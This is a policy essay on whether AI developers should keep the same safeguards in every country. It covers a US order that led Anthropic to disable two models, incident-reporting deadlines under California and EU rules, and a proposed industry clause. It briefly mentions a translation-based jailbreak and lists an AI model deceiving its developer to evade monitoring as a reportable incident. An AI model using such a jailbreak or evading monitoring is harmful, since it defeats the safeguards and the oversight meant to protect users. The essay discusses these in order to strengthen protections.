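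A developer that wants to give some users more freedom can choose them by who they are rather than where they live. A verified security firm in Nairobi may have a better claim to that freedom than an anonymous user in San Francisco. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as its Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, and the company offered it to far fewer customers.

AI safeguards can be unintentionally weaker in some languages than in others. Researchers have got past the safeguards of earlier chatbots by translating a harmful request from English into a language with much less training data. Newer models may do better, but a filter that works in English still needs testing in Swahili or Bengali before a company can claim to protect everyone equally. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to list the languages a model supports,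 but not to report how well its safeguards work in each. Anyone with a translation tool can exploit the weaker safeguards, whatever country they are in.

### Where geographic limits fail

A website can usually estimate a visitor's location from their internet address, although the visitor can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. Checking nationality is much harder, as Anthropic found on 12 June 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

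A US order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

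Remote access also makes it difficult to vary safeguards by country. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), people also reach a model through other companies' internal tools, autonomous agents and software that forwards their requests. If a travel agency in a country where the model lacks a safeguard builds it into an app, a customer in Lyon may use the version without the safeguard, and the developer won't know where she is.

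Geographic limits work better when a company chooses its customers individually, because it can vet a short list of customers more closely than millions of people who sign up online. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI restricted a limited release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

For safety purposes, publishing a model's weights in one country means publishing them everywhere. A licence can forbid people in certain countries to use the model, but the developer cannot see who copies the file.

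### Withholding a product from Europe

Companies can also keep a whole product out of a region. In June 2026, Apple announced that it could not currently launch Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Lung's *Regulators refusing to engage* reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Apple said that regulators' reading of the law would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data, and that the European Commission had rejected its proposals for a European version. The Commission had not yet responded, so this is only Apple's side of the dispute.

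Europeans would still get the assistant on Macs and Apple Watches but not on iPhones, which suggests that the restriction depended more on what a law covered than on how dangerous the product was. Apple makes both the phone and its software, so it can enforce this kind of split more easily than a developer whose model runs inside other companies' apps.

The Apple case involves competition law, and most earlier delays had little to do with AI safety rules either. tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om* summarises a GovAI study of 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11 percent of releases came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, and data protection law was the biggest regulatory obstacle. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, and GovAI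 attributes the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. The EU's AI Act is too recent for these figures to show much about its effect.

If a company cannot meet a common safety standard in some country, it can legitimately keep its promise by not releasing its product there, because withholding a product does not give anyone a weaker safeguard. People do lose the use of the product while they wait, as Claude users in Europe did when the web version of one model arrived 71 days late.

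### One model in three places

Suppose a large Californian developer releases one model on the same day in California, the EU and a country with no AI law. It has signed the EU code's safety chapter and applies the three questions above. The first three rows of the table show what it keeps the same in all three places, and the other rows show what the law requires in each.

| | California | European Union | Country without AI law |
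|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights | Same | Same | Same |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Same | Same | Same |
| Filters on biological and cyber misuse | Same | Same | Same |
| Test results | Published summary | Full report to the AI Office, with a public summary if necessary | No duty |
| Internal use | Risk summary to the state, normally every three months | Description in the report to the AI Office | No duty |
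| Thieves copy the weights, but nobody is hurt | No incident report | Report within 5 days | No duty |
| The model seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid | Within 15 days, if it meets the state's definition of a critical safety incident | Within 2 days | No duty |
| A user dies after following the model's advice | Usually no incident report | Within 10 days | No duty |
| The model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which raises catastrophic risk | Within 15 days | No fixed deadline, unless it causes a listed harm | No duty |
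| A critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | No separate deadline | No duty |
| Content and age limits | Local rules | Local rules | The developer's own minimum |

California's deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident, while the EU's run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The EU deadlines also apply if the developer has good reason to suspect a link. The EU code allows for exceptional circumstances but asks for more after the first report: an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It allows up to 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to Kodama and Chen.

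Neither the EU text nor the California text is stricter throughout. California does not count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident unless someone dies or is injured, so a developer based there may never have to report a theft to the state that it must report to Brussels within five days. But California does require a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. A developer that adopted the EU's list worldwide would therefore miss some of the earliest warnings. It would do better to follow whichever text sets the earlier deadline for each kind of incident.

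The country without AI law has a more serious problem, because it may never hear about an incident. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. If thieves used stolen model weights to attack hospitals in Jakarta, the developer might have informed two governments but not Indonesia's. It could send Indonesia a version of the report it had already written with little extra work.

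### Staff who raise concerns

An engineer anywhere in the company may be the first to notice that someone is copying a model's weights. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees whose contracts come under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026. An engineer at the same company's office in a third country may not be covered by either California or EU law.

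The company cannot give that engineer access to a Californian court or stop local prosecutors from charging her under a secrecy law. But it can give her access to the same anonymous channel and promise not to dismiss her for using it. Kodama and Chen describe a similar promise in the EU code as a commitment, but the code lists it only as an example of a healthy risk culture, so the company should state its promise separately.

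### Content and minors

Rules on content leave the most room for differences. Countries set different age limits, disagree about gambling and drugs, and restrict election advertising in different ways, and most of the consequences fall on the people who live under those rules. National laws can also affect how a company carries out a commitment. One country might require identity documents to prove a user's age while another forbids the company to keep them, so the company may need different age checks to give children the same protection.

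Some protections for children should still be the same everywhere. Sexual images of a child can spread to any country within minutes, and X did not prevent that when it blocked some images only where they were illegal. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, the injury is mostly local, so under the three questions the developer could drop its safeguard in a country without a relevant law. That would be a bad result, because a teenager there needs the safeguard just as much. The three questions address what is practical and who bears the risk, but a policy also needs a rule about which reasons justify offering less protection in some countries.

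### A model clause

A clause for an industry-wide commitment could read as follows:

1. The company will protect model weights, test for dangerous capabilities, control internal use, halt work on models whose risk is too high, and block help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks to the same standard in every country.
2. The company may add protections in a country where the law or local conditions call for them.
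3. The company will publish every difference between countries, with its reasons, within 30 days of introducing it.
4. The absence of a law is not a reason to give people less protection.
5. If a law prevents the company from keeping a commitment, the company will depart from it only as far as that law requires, use the nearest lawful alternative, and tell the public what it can. If it can no longer meet the standard in the first paragraph, it will withhold the product.
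6. An independent reviewer will compare the company's conduct in several countries, including at least one without AI law, and publish the findings.

The common floor in the first paragraph could be very low, because companies may agree only to what the least willing of them already does. The chemical industry's global charter had that weakness. AI companies can start from a better text, the EU code's safety chapter, which several leading developers have already signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. But each company would still choose its own risk limits, so the clause could lead a company to apply the same lax limits in every country.

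Local additions carry a different danger, because a government can call almost anything a safety measure. In the name of preventing extremism, it might ask a developer to report users who criticise officials. The second paragraph does not cover such a request, because it covers only protections that leave the floor intact, and exposing users to arrest does not protect them. If the government turns its request into a legal order, the conflict procedure applies, and the company has to justify complying.

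A public list of differences might also show attackers where safeguards are weakest, but this isn't a good reason for secrecy because the floor forbids companies from weakening their biological and cyber safeguards by country. The list should mostly contain age limits, content rules and reporting duties. For sensitive details, companies could follow SB 53, which lets developers redact information for security but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Some of the reasons will probably be vague at first, but journalists and regulators can ask about a vague reason more easily than about a difference nobody disclosed.

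One objection to the fourth paragraph is that it could override a democratic decision, since a parliament may have considered a rule and rejected it. A company can reasonably cite that rejection when the harm is local, just as it can cite a shortage of doctors when it allows more detailed medical advice. It cannot cite the mere absence of a law, since many countries have no AI law because their officials have not had time to write one. The fourth paragraph will also cost companies money where rivals offer less protection, especially for safeguards that customers dislike. Limiting the uniform standard to severe and cross-border risks, with a short set of minimum protections for children, keeps that cost down.

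A careful conflict procedure may be too slow for a real emergency. Anthropic could not have spent weeks negotiating over an order that took effect at once and gave no details of the security concern. It disabled the affected models, left its others running, and explained the decision publicly the same day. This suggests a workable rule for companies under sudden legal pressure, which is to withdraw the product rather than weaken the safeguard, and argue about the order afterwards. The rule will not help when a government orders a company to keep the product running without the safeguard. The company must then be prepared to leave the country, which is much harder if it has staff there.

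Outside review may turn into another check of paperwork, as it did in the chemical industry. The reviewer should therefore test what users get. It could send the same 500 dangerous requests from five countries in ten languages and compare how often the model refuses. Reviewers need protection to do this honestly, and the EU code offers an example. Under the code, companies should give enough independent evaluators free access after release, should not retaliate against those who follow its rules, and should not normally delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers warn EU leaders that the EU's most demanding rules rest on companies' own declarations. European regulators could therefore use the results of such tests too.

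Finally, many companies may refuse to sign. Meta rejected the EU code, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have preferred domestic pledges. A company that sells mainly in countries without AI law has even less reason to accept a standard that nobody there can enforce. The clause might still attract some of them because it leaves most content rules to each country, so Chinese and American developers could both sign without adopting each other's rules on speech. Others will object to the floor itself. Lowering it until they agreed would let every signatory drop protections against the harms most likely to cross borders. It would be better to start with fewer companies and leave the rest to governments that can require them to meet the floor before selling in their markets.
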